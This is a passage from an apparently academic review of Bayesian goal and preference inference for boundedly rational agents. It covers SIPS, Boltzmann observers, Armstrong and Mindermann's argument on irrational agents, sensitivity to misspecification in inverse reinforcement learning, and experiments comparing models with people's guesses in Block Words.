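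An observer adapted from Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method had ruled out the red gem by then. When the key was gone, it went back to giving all three gems equal probability, since no plan could reach any of them. In a similar scene where the actor could still reach the yellow gem, it inferred yellow.

### Accuracy and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which here means the Boltzmann observer, on four kinds of problem. The paths included optimal ones and ones from the limited planner. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when the actor was halfway through its path:

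| Problem | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann | Boltzmann, paths known in advance | Seconds per step, SIPS | Seconds per step, Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi rides | 3 | 56% | 42% | 44% | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 60% | 0.9 | 154 |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 84% | 49% | 80% | 4.2 | 64 |
| Computer intrusion | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% | 28 | 1,069 |

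The plain Boltzmann observer was at chance on the gems and the intrusions because it ran out of computing time before it had worked out useful values, so those results are little evidence that the Boltzmann rule is wrong. When the researchers gave it the paths in advance, which an observer could never have in practice, it did about as well as SIPS. On taxi rides, even the plain version beat SIPS by three-quarters of the way through, 92 percent to 67. The running times come from different computers and programming languages, but the numbers of states visited show a similar gap. In the gem maze, SIPS visited about 2,100 states and the Boltzmann observer about 250,000.

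The adapted version of Ramírez and Geffner's method was usually more accurate than SIPS. On imperfect paths in the blocks problems, it ranked the true word first every time at the halfway point, compared with 90 percent of the time for SIPS, but took about nine times as long per step.

These tests don't cover failed plans very well, since most of the problems don't allow an irreversible mistake. The researchers also left out step 5 of the algorithm because it is slow and hard to tune, although they say that inferring goals from failed plans requires it. The reported speeds are therefore for a simpler observer than the one that inferred that the blue gem was the goal.

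In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly Rational Planning Agents* (2020), one reviewer raised a more basic objection, calling the evaluation circular because the same planner produced the imperfect paths and interpreted them. The researchers responded by testing SIPS on paths from other planners and from five people. Three-quarters of the way through the people's paths, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent in the blocks problems, compared with 73 and 87 percent on paths from its own planner. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how often the five people planned badly.

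SIPS can also fail when its model of the actor is correct. In the blocks problems, one simulated actor judged its progress only by counting the parts of the goal still undone. It behaved so erratically that SIPS inferred the right goal 37 percent of the time, even when SIPS assumed exactly that planner.

The researchers also asked people to watch ten paths through the maze, six of them inefficient or failed, and to rate the gems every six steps. The correlation with people's average ratings was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for the Boltzmann observer. This pilot study had eight subjects according to the paper and five according to its supplement.

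### Slips, bad plans and misspelled words

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, ran a larger comparison of the model with people and added two kinds of mistake to the model. At each step the actor may carry out the wrong action or temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one.

In the maze experiment, 18 people watched 16 paths. In one, the actor used a key on the first door to the red gem and couldn't open the second. People inferred that the actor wanted the red gem as soon as the first door opened, although they knew it would never get there. The bounded model made the same inference. The Boltzmann model shifted probability towards the yellow gem, the only one the actor could still reach without a key.

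In the second experiment, 27 people watched an actor spell one of five words with a tower of blocks. The actor meant to spell PEAR but built PAER. People inferred PEAR once all four letters were in place. The Boltzmann model rated REAP as more likely, because turning PAER into REAP takes four moves and turning it into PEAR takes six. Its inference depends only on the number of moves remaining, so an error near the end can make the wrong word seem more likely.

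Across all the paths, the bounded model's correlation with people's average judgments was 0.87 in the maze and 0.86 with the blocks. But its advantage depended on the type of mistake. In the maze, models that allowed only for random slips did slightly better than the bounded model when the actor had only slipped, and much worse when it had planned badly. With the blocks, the Boltzmann model did well even on bad plans, perhaps because the actor had to undo only one or two moves, which can look like slips.

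The Boltzmann model fit the maze judgments best when it treated actions as almost random. This was at β = 0.125, the lowest value the researchers tried, where a move 2 units worse than another is only 1.3 times less likely. With a β that low, the observer learns little from good behaviour.

Participants could infer an agent's goal without identifying its mistake. When Alanqary and colleagues asked directly, 81 percent noticed a mistake in the maze task and 70 percent in the blocks task, but people correctly identified the wrong actions only 20 percent of the time. The researchers designed the paths to contain the kinds of mistake their model represents, so the experiments can't show how common such mistakes are outside the laboratory.

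Many systems still use the Boltzmann rule alone, including *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which works from written descriptions. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), which handles open-ended lists of goals, combines the two ideas. At each step, its actor improves its estimates with a limited search and then chooses among actions by the Boltzmann rule.

### Inferring how far ahead someone looks

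The observers above assume a typical search budget, but people differ. In the invented scene, 14 of 30 actors who wanted blue opened the wrong door. Suppose that only 1 in 30 experts who wanted blue would open it, the same rate as for actors who wanted yellow. An observer who knew the actor was an expert would then learn nothing about the goal from the mistake. If novices and experts are equally common, an observer who sees the door opened should assign a probability of 15/17, or 0.88, to the actor wanting the blue gem, and the same probability to the actor being a novice.

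Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat the amount of computation an actor does as an unknown and estimate it along with the goal. Their model matched or beat Boltzmann models on routes, human utterances and chess moves, and the budgets it inferred correlated with chess players' skill.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let foresight change from moment to moment. Their program learns one reward function for a whole group of people, and several policies that each add up the reward over a fixed number of steps. A learned estimate stands in for everything later. A separate network then decides how much weight each policy gets in each situation. The researchers used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking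 on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's most probable action was the one the person took, in episodes held back from training:

| Method | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited foresight | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying people's choices, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

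Limiting how far ahead a model plans improves its predictions of people, and letting that depth vary improves them further, but a program that simply copies people predicts them best. These gains are also weaker evidence about goals than they seem, because the inferred rewards correlated at 0.75 and 0.86 with those from the method with unlimited foresight, nearly as high as the correlation between two runs of the same method. Kim and colleagues learn the reward first, with all depths weighted equally, and fit the depths afterwards, so knowing how far someone looks ahead can't correct the estimate of what they want. On the highway, the measured change in depth near another car was also only weakly reproducible between training runs.

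### Mistakes that more search wouldn't prevent

To an observer, forgetting looks like short-sightedness. An actor that worked out it needed the other keys, then forgot on the way, would open the same wrong door as one that never looked ahead. The actor in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' model can't forget in this way, because it keeps its plan until the plan ends. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues, 2026) models the two limits separately, with a simulated planner that looks a limited number of steps ahead and remembers only the last few values it uncovered. The observer infers both limits from the planner's behaviour, but already knows its goal.

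Habit is harder to model as a search. Someone who drives to their old office on the first day of a new job hasn't searched at all, and their route may lead away from the new office from the start. A planner guided by distance would almost never produce it. *GRAIL* instead learns from recordings how actors behave, including their consistent biases. When actors were inefficient, this raised F1 by roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method can't help with a habit that nobody has recorded.

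Temptation changes what the actor wants. On one reading of Evans and colleagues' story, the man who set out for the vegetarian café and ended up with a donut may have planned his route perfectly. An observer who allows only for limited search would have to conclude that he either wanted donuts all along or got lost. Alanqary and colleagues list such changes of preference, along with limits on what people are able to do, among the errors their model leaves out. An observer could add these to the model, but each addition gives another way to explain the same steps, making the actor's goal harder to identify.

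## Why behaviour alone does not separate goals from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that an observer who assumes nothing about how a person makes mistakes can't rule out any goal, however much of the person's behaviour the observer sees. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

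Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward and a planner. The reward, R, assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each state. The planner, p, turns the reward into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. The person's behaviour, p(R), is a list of what they would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows this list and how the world works, and so can predict every action. The observer only has to divide the behaviour into a reward and a planner.

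### Three explanations for a cup of coffee

Suppose that Alice, whom the robot watched at breakfast, can make either coffee or juice, and always makes coffee. Here are three pairs of reward and planner that produce this behaviour:

| | Reward for coffee | Reward for juice | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational Alice | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Contrary Alice | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
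| Habitual Alice | 0 | 0 | Makes coffee, whatever the rewards |

Suppose Alice chooses coffee over juice every morning. She may prefer coffee and choose rationally, prefer juice but always choose against her preference, or have no preference and choose coffee out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choice, so watching more breakfasts won't separate them. But an assistant should make coffee in the first case and juice in the second, and in the third Alice gains nothing from either.

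The habitual planner fits Alice's behaviour with any reward, because it ignores the reward. Alice might long for juice and still make coffee every day, so the observer can't rule out any reward. If her rewards are −1 for coffee and 1 for juice, an assistant that always makes her coffee gives her 2 points less each day than it could. An assistant that chooses the drink by tossing a coin each morning loses only 1 point on average, whichever drink she prefers, and no other policy has a better worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show more generally that, whatever an assistant does, there is some reward under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could.

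Rational Alice seems the sensible choice here only because nothing suggests that Alice made a mistake. For any behaviour, the same method assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. It would imply that the actor who used its only key on the wrong door wanted to open that door and get stuck.

### Why the simplest pair isn't the sensible one

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward.

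If a pair fits Alice's behaviour, running its planner on its reward reproduces that behaviour, so the pair cannot be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The three pairs in the table come close to this minimum, since each needs only a program for the behaviour and a short addition, such as "she wants whatever she does" or "she does this regardless". A sensible pair must also specify which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were.

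Suppose the sensible pair takes 50 more bits to describe than the pair on which Alice wants whatever she does. If each extra bit halves the prior probability, the sensible pair starts out about a quadrillion times less likely. Both pairs predict the same actions, so the likelihoods cancel and no observation can change the odds.

Simplicity can't distinguish a sensible account of someone's goals from its exact opposite. The shortest program for Alice's behaviour might work by computing what she really wants and how she really thinks, which would put the sensible pair among the simplest. But the other three pairs could use the same program with a line or two added. Contrary Alice also has a counterpart for every sensible pair, because we can reverse the reward and have the planner reverse it back, which adds only two minus signs. Differences of a few bits depend on the programming language.

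Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the three pairs are close to the simplest, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture, but don't prove, that the sensible pair is more complex. Their evidence is that human biases are full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include such details.

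### What an assumption about temptation adds

To infer more from behaviour, the observer has to assume something about how people choose. Under the Boltzmann rule, for example, people are more likely to take better actions than worse ones, which excludes both contrary Alice and habitual Alice. Evans and colleagues, who studied the man who headed for a vegetarian café and ended up at a donut shop, make a more detailed assumption about temptation.

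In their model, a person may divide the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient they are. This rule, called hyperbolic discounting, can reverse a preference as time passes. For example, someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when day 30 comes.

In an example with invented numbers, the café is worth 12 to the man, a donut is worth 8, and k is 1. The donut shop is 6 steps from his starting point and the café is 8:

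| Where he is | Value of the donut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 / 7 = 1.14 | 12 / 9 = 1.33 |
| One step from the donut shop | 8 / 2 = 4 | 12 / 4 = 3 |

He sets out for the café but gives in to the donut shop on the way. Evans and colleagues call a person *naive* if they don't foresee this. A *sophisticated* person with the same tastes foresees it and would take a 9-step route that avoids the donut shop, since the café's value by that route, 12 / 10 = 1.2, is still higher than the donut shop's 1.14.

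The program infers a person's tastes, beliefs, impatience and randomness together. Its input was three trips, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café by the longer route. Counting visits suggests that the person prefers donuts. A model without temptation reaches the same conclusion and has to treat the café trip as noise. The model with temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 percent also thought the person preferred the café, with a margin of error of 7 points. That is too close to an even split to show that people usually reason like the model. But the two models' results do show that an assumption about mistakes can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same three trips.

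The assumption also determines what counts as the person's real preference, which the trips alone can't show. In the model, it is whatever they would choose without discounting. Someone else might say that the man really wants donuts, because that is what he wants when he can have one. Evans and colleagues mention a person who smokes every day and wishes to quit. Most of us would say this person really wants to quit, but a model could predict every cigarette and still count smoking as the real preference.

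### What a wrong assumption costs

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and compared an observer who knew the bias with one who always assumed the Boltzmann rule. Wrongly assuming the Boltzmann rule harmed the observer's inferences much more than the biases themselves did.

One bias that can mislead an observer is short-sightedness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prize worth 5 is 4 steps away, another worth 10 is 6 steps away, and each step costs 1. Someone who can see only 4 steps ahead takes the nearer prize. An observer who assumes the person can see both prizes, and knows the farther one is worth 10, infers that the nearer one is worth at least about 8. An observer who knows the person is short-sighted infers only that the nearer prize was worth the walk, and learns nothing about the value of the other.

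Chan and colleagues also found that a bias can make inference easier than perfect rationality does, if the observer models it correctly. For example, if Alice chose perfectly, she would make coffee every day whether she liked it a little more than juice or far more. If she follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, she makes coffee 73 percent of the time when it is worth 1 unit more than juice and 88 percent of the time when it is worth 2 units more, so an observer can infer the strength of her preference from how often she lapses. But an observer who mistook those lapses for a real desire for juice would do worse than one who had watched a perfect chooser.

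Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, a small error in the model of the person can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any model of someone choosing from a continuous range of actions, and any set of observations, they construct a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person's behaviour differs from the model only in tiny regions around the actions the observer saw.

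In an example from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a point between 0 and 1, and the observer assumes that people who like low numbers tend to pick low ones. This person does like low numbers but is also extremely fond of a sliver right next to 1. The observer sees a single pick of 1 and wrongly infers that the person likes high numbers. The sliver is so narrow that the observer's model of the person's behaviour is almost identical overall to the correct one. Real biases are unlikely to fall exactly on the choice the observer sees, and Hong and colleagues don't expect this to happen often in practice.

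They also give a condition under which small errors stay small, called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, as the reward for something rises, an action that has become less likely must not become more likely again. The average squared error in the reward is then at most

(2 / c) × D

D measures how far the model's choice probabilities are from the person's, and c measures how sharply those probabilities respond to the reward. Halving D halves this limit, while a small c makes it loose. For a Boltzmann choice between two options, the sharpness is β² × q(1 − q), where q is the probability of picking the first option. If q is one half, c is one sixteenth as large for an actor with β = 0.25 as for one with β = 1, so the limit is sixteen times as large for the same D.

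The condition can fail even in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which going up is the best move if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If someone goes up, the reward could be either low or high, and a slight change in the model can switch the estimate from one to the other.

Hong and colleagues tested whether a small mismatch between the observer's model of a person and the person's actual behaviour typically causes a large error in the inferred reward. They simulated short-sighted people and people with false beliefs about how their actions work, and recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The players underestimated gravity and often crashed before reaching the pad. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the researchers made the model more like the players, with no sign that a small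 mismatch caused a large error. In each of these tests, the observer had to infer only one number, such as the location of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assumed that a single reward fits the data best, which sets aside the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

### How much the observer needs to get right

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked exactly which errors in an observer's model of an agent are harmless when the observer has unlimited data. The answer depends on what the observer wants to know. Suppose Alice likes coffee best, then juice, then tea. She makes coffee 60 percent of the time, tea 30 percent and juice 10 percent, because the tea is next to the coffee. An observer using the Boltzmann rule will correctly infer that coffee is her favourite, but will wrongly infer that she prefers tea to juice. If the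 coffee runs out, an assistant relying on that observer will make her tea.

| The observer assumes | Finds the best course of action | Ranks every course of action correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | Only if the person is perfectly rational | Not even then |
| The Boltzmann rule | If the best action in every situation is also the most frequent | Only if the person follows the Boltzmann rule, with any β |

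A wrong β is harmless in the bottom row because it only scales all the inferred rewards together. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that, within certain limits, the loss from a wrong β grows at most with the square of the error. The upper bound on the loss for a 10 percent error is therefore 1/25 of the bound for a 50 percent error.

The example of the actor at the junction is consistent with this. A wrong β made the observer far too sure of the goal after only two steps, but the observer would eventually have identified the right one. The error matters mainly to an assistant that has to act early.

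It is more serious for the observer to be wrong about how much the person discounts the future or about what actions do. Skalse and Abate show that either error makes nearly every natural model lose its guarantee. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They had earlier presumed that an almost correct discount rate would give an almost correct reward.

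Skalse and Abate also criticise the measure that Hong and colleagues used, the squared distance between two rewards. If one reward gives coffee 0.01 and juice 0, and another gives coffee 0 and juice 0.01, the distance between them is tiny, but they rank the drinks in opposite orders. If juice is worth 0, rewards of 1 and 100 for coffee are far apart but lead to the same choice. An observer could therefore score well on this measure and still make the wrong drink. Skalse and Abate look for guarantees that hold for every reward, while Hong and colleagues tested a few plausible biases. A designer who can't tolerate a rare disaster has more reason to worry than one who can correct mistakes as they arise.

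A good fit to the data does not show that the observer's model of choice is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring fits a noisily optimal person with some reward. If the person does not choose that way, the inferred reward may not be their own. For example, if Alice usually acted against her preferences and made coffee 88 percent of the time because she disliked it, a Boltzmann observer would fit her behaviour perfectly but infer that she liked coffee.

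People who are still learning are particularly hard to interpret, because their early actions don't reflect what they would do later. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that some methods can still recover preferences from watching such a person, and that in other settings no guarantee is possible. Watching for longer sometimes helps. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulates an observer watching a learner choose among four options over 2,000 rounds. The observer was wrong about how uncertain the learner was at the start, but its errors were largest early on and generally shrank.

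### Learning the biases from data

If hand-written models of how people plan are wrong, a program might learn the planner from examples instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* by training a neural network to imitate how the person plans. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong one, but the network only approximated planning, and the loss from that approximation was much larger than the gain from learning. The researchers recommend combining data with what is already known about human biases.

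Learning a planner also requires a way to tell it apart from the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is known and using it to learn how behaviour relates to reward. For example, we could pay Alice a pound for every mug of coffee she makes and nothing for juice. If she makes coffee, she isn't contrary, at least when it comes to money. But we know the reward only if we assume that she wants the money, and we must also assume that she chooses her own breakfast the same way she chooses what to make for pay.

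### Watching Alice in other kitchens

Observing the person in more situations is a natural reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, but it solves a different problem, which arises even if the observer knows exactly how the person chooses. Suppose an observer thinks Alice gets a point for opening the cupboard and loses a point for taking out her mug. The two cancel, so she would behave just as if she cared only about the coffee. Researchers call such a change to the reward *potential shaping*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both explain that behaviour in one environment can't distinguish rewards that differ only in this way, and the lecture note adds that richer data doesn't help.

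If we put the mug on the table, only an Alice who enjoys opening the cupboard would still open it, so the two rewards predict different actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work showing that combining several environments reduces this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that, if the environments are different enough, the inferred reward will work in a new environment even if the observer can't identify it completely.

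Another kitchen may also expose a habit. If coffee becomes very expensive and Alice switches to juice, she wasn't making coffee regardless of the consequences. But an observer could still say that her habit is to make coffee when it is cheap and juice when it isn't. Contrary Alice gets everything backwards, including price and effort, so she makes the same choice as rational Alice in every kitchen. The recent results on environments don't help here because they all take the person's way of choosing as given.

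### Asking Alice

Asking Alice what she wants doesn't solve the problem, because speaking is also an action, and an observer who assumes nothing about how actions relate to goals can't interpret her answer. If she says "coffee", rational Alice is telling the truth. Contrary Alice prefers juice and wants the observer to know it, but she does the opposite of what would achieve this, so she says "coffee" too. Habitual Alice says "coffee" because she always does.

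An observer who assumes that people usually mean what they say can learn a lot by asking them. If a man says he keeps buying donuts and regrets it, the observer learns more from that sentence than from the three trips. But people's accounts of themselves can change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of questions changed how people described their own values. In another experiment, researchers argued for one answer to a puzzle about rational choice, and some participants changed their minds about which answer was rational. An assistant that asks twice may get two different answers and would then have to decide which to act on.

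### What people assume about one another

In everyday life, nobody takes contrary Alice seriously. People judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to human observers as well as machines, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which goals are plausible. One-year-olds are surprised by a needless jump, which suggests that people expect efficient action from an early age.

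A machine could borrow these assumptions, and the Boltzmann rule is a crude way of doing so. An observer who assumes that people mostly act to get what they want can dismiss contrary Alice, but not habitual Alice, because people do have habits, such as driving to an old office on the first day of a new job. To rule out habit, the observer also needs evidence from a change in price or routine.

Shared assumptions help less in cases like the donut shop, where people disagree about whether someone gave in to temptation or simply wanted a donut. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a comparison of American and Indian observers, who gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. An assistant that adopted one group's assumptions could misread members of the other while still accurately predicting what they do next.

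## Block Words: guessing a goal when the list of goals is open

An observer who shares people's assumptions about how others choose still has to think of the right goal. In most of the cases so far, the observer chose from a given list, such as the three letters in the mazes, the three trucks on the campus, or the roughly 20 words in Ramírez and Geffner's programs. We have no such list in everyday life. In an example from *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, a friend gets up from the couch and walks to the kitchen. We think of a snack or a cup of tea unprompted, and if the friend opens the fridge, the snack becomes more likely. Bayes' rule explains how we choose between the two, but not how we thought of them.

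### Several goals at once

An observer looking for a single goal can check each one on the list, so the work grows in proportion to the list's length. It grows much faster if the actor may have several goals at once. Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, describes a mother who hears her son's stomach rumble and watches him search the kitchen, reject a sour apple and eat a candy bar. She infers that he was hungry and also wanted something sweet. The maze models can't represent this because they allow the actor only one goal at a time, or a subgoal on the way to one. Blokpoel shows that those models are tractable (a program can compute their answers in polynomial time) but considers them too specific.

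If the son could have any combination of 20 wishes, there would be about a million combinations, and with 50 wishes more than a quadrillion. A fast method would have to avoid checking them all. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues, in work of the same title, prove that finding the most probable combination is NP-hard, so a fast method that always worked would also solve a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast method exists.

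The proof turns a logic puzzle into a case of goal inference. The puzzle has statements, each true or false, and rules such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is false". Each goal stands for a statement and each observed action for a rule. A combination of goals explains the actions only if it satisfies every rule, so an observer who could always find such a combination quickly could also solve any puzzle of this kind quickly.

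*Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017) illustrates how running time grows with problem size n. If each step takes a hundredth of a millisecond, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes about 10 seconds when n is 20 and about 357 years when n is 50. A method that needs n² steps takes 25 milliseconds when n is 50.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and everyday situations may be easier. Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013), in *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, worked out which restrictions help. Inference counts as tractable under a restriction if the time grows steeply only with the quantities that the restriction keeps small. These are the results as Zeppi and Blokpoel summarise them:

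| What is small or clear | Tractable? |
|---|---|
| Few observed actions, few available actions, few goals at once | No |
| Few observed actions, few available actions, few candidates for each goal | No |
| Few goals at once, few candidates for each goal | Yes |
| One explanation far more probable than the rest, few candidates for each goal | Yes |

Both tractable cases require a short list of candidates. If someone pursues three goals at once, each from a list of 10, there are 1,000 possible combinations, and with lists of 1,000 there are a billion.

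Zeppi and Blokpoel used these results to test the idea that culture makes people easier to understand by teaching them the same habits. They accept that customs could limit how many goals people pursue at once or make behaviour less ambiguous, but they know of no cultural mechanism that shortens the list of candidate goals. They suggest that people may also select the relevant candidates, which is itself a notoriously hard problem.

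### Why approximation alone doesn't help

Psychologists who favour Bayesian models often reply that people only approximate the best answer. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij point out in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximating is also NP-hard in general. This holds both for finding an explanation almost as probable as the best one and for finding one whose probability is at least some fixed value, however low.

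Kwisthout and van Rooij, in *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference*, distinguish three senses of "approximate": an explanation can be nearly as probable as the best one, resemble it, or be likely to be the best one. If the mother concluded that her son was hungry and wanted something sour, her explanation would resemble the right one but be improbable, because he rejected the apple.

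In sampling, the observer draws explanations at random and takes a majority vote to find one that is likely to be the best. If there are two explanations and each draw has a 90 percent chance of picking the better one, a majority of three draws is right 97 percent of the time. If the chance is only 60 percent, the observer needs about 65 draws to be right 95 percent of the time, and if it is 51 percent, about 6,800. Kwisthout and van Rooij note that the number of draws needed can grow exponentially with the number of things the observer can't see. They show that a few draws are enough under certain conditions, and ask anyone who relies on sampling to say which conditions they assume and why people would meet them.

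Blokpoel adds that if people use a shortcut, the shortcut is the real model of how they think, and psychologists have to describe it and check that it is fast enough.

### Proposing words from a few stacked letters

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) proposes a shortcut, sampling goals that suit what the observer sees, but leaves it to future work. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues built and tested a method of this kind in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, using a game called Block Words.

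An actor stacks lettered blocks to spell a word from top to bottom, and an observer has to guess the word. Earlier versions of the game gave the observer 5 to 20 candidate words. In this version, the word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which allowed 145 to 807 words per scene.

The method extends the particle filter that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used for doors, keys and gems, where the possible goals were fixed. It now adds new goals as it goes. After each move, the program does the following:

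1. **Propose.** It picks a partial word, usually the tower the actor has just added to, and completes it using statistics on which letters tend to follow others in English. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, it considers whether the actor moved a block to reach one underneath. It draws N words this way.
2. **Simulate.** For each new word, it runs a planner with a limited search and uses the Boltzmann rule to compute how probable all the moves so far would be if that word were the goal.
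3. **Weight.** It multiplies this probability by the word's prior and divides by the probability of having proposed the word. Without the division, a word that comes easily to mind would gain weight just by coming up often.
4. **Update.** It multiplies the weight of each word it already held by the probability of the latest move.
5. **Resample.** It draws N words from the whole collection in proportion to their weights, and merges duplicates.

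Proposing words takes little compute because it uses only letters. Although the planner takes a lot of compute, the program has to run it on only the few proposed words instead of all 807.

### Why "pink" comes up and then goes away

Suppose the actor has placed I on top of N and K. The program proposes *pink* as a possible goal based on these letters. Then the actor stacks T on P. P would still complete the word, but an actor who wanted *pink* would now have to take T off before using P.

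An invented example shows how much this matters. T starts on top of S, P lies free on the table, and *pink* and *sink* are equally likely before T moves. Lifting a block and putting it down each have an action cost of 1, and β = 1, the value that best fitted people's answers.

| | Extra cost for *pink* | Extra cost for *sink* | Probability of *pink* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actor lifts T off S | 2 | 0 | 0.12 |
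| The actor puts T on P | 2 | 0 | 0.02 |

An actor who wants *sink* has to lift T to reach S, and can put T on P as easily as on the table. Both moves are wasteful for *pink*, and each makes *pink* about 7.4 times less likely relative to *sink*. At this low a weight, resampling will probably drop *pink*. If the program proposes *pink* again later, it gets a low weight at once, because step 2 accounts for every earlier move.

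### Comparing the guesses with people's

The researchers recruited 100 people, each of whom saw 8 of 16 scenes. The video paused at several points, and participants typed as many guesses as they liked and removed any they no longer believed. A correct word among n guesses earned a bonus of 10 cents divided by n, which discouraged long lists. The researchers gave each of a participant's n guesses a probability of 1/n. They excluded 175 of the 800 responses because the participants never updated their guesses or never removed any.

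There were four kinds of scenes. In some, the letters already stacked were a good guide to the word. In others, the letters suggested words that would have made the moves irrational, as with *pink*. A third group were garden paths, where the early moves suggested a plausible but wrong word. In the rest, the word was long or uncommon, such as *wizard* or *aft*.

Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues compared their method with an exact observer, which runs the planner for every possible word, and with the proposals alone. Their main score compares people's probabilities with a model's by adding up the smaller of the two for each word and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. If people split evenly between *pink* and *sink* and a model is certain of *sink*, the score is 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33. They relied less on correlation, the usual measure, because two lists of several hundred probabilities can correlate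 strongly just because both consist mostly of zeros.

| Method | Similarity to people | Probability given to the true word | Seconds per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals and planner, 2 guesses | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Proposals and planner, 50 guesses | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Exact, every word | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.3 |
| Proposals alone, 2 guesses | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.0004 |
| Proposals alone, 50 guesses | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.003 |

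The combined method scored between 0.33 and 0.36, depending on the number of guesses. One half of the participants had a similarity of 0.44 to the other half, so 0.44 is a better target for a model than 1. The combined method closes about a third of the gap between the exact observer's score of 0.31 and that target. For a single pair of answers, a score of 0.31 means that the two share 47 percent of their probability, 0.35 means 52 percent, and 0.44 means 61 percent.

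These gaps are weak evidence on their own. The choice of which partial word to complete affected the score just as much. When the program completed a randomly chosen tower instead, the combined method with two guesses scored 0.29, below the exact observer. The researchers chose the better rule and the number of guesses by how well they fitted the same participants. Two guesses scored only 0.01 higher than 50 guesses. The stronger evidence for two is that it best reproduced how much people's answers varied, although people's answers also vary because they know different words.

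The scenes designed to separate the methods are more informative. Where the letters suggested words that would be irrational goals given the actor's moves, people and the combined method were both considerably more accurate than the proposals alone. In one such scene, the actor stacked M on F. This makes *make* and *fake* poor guesses, because the actor would have to undo the move to spell either, but it doesn't affect *take*. People and both methods that use a planner accounted for this, but the proposals alone did not.

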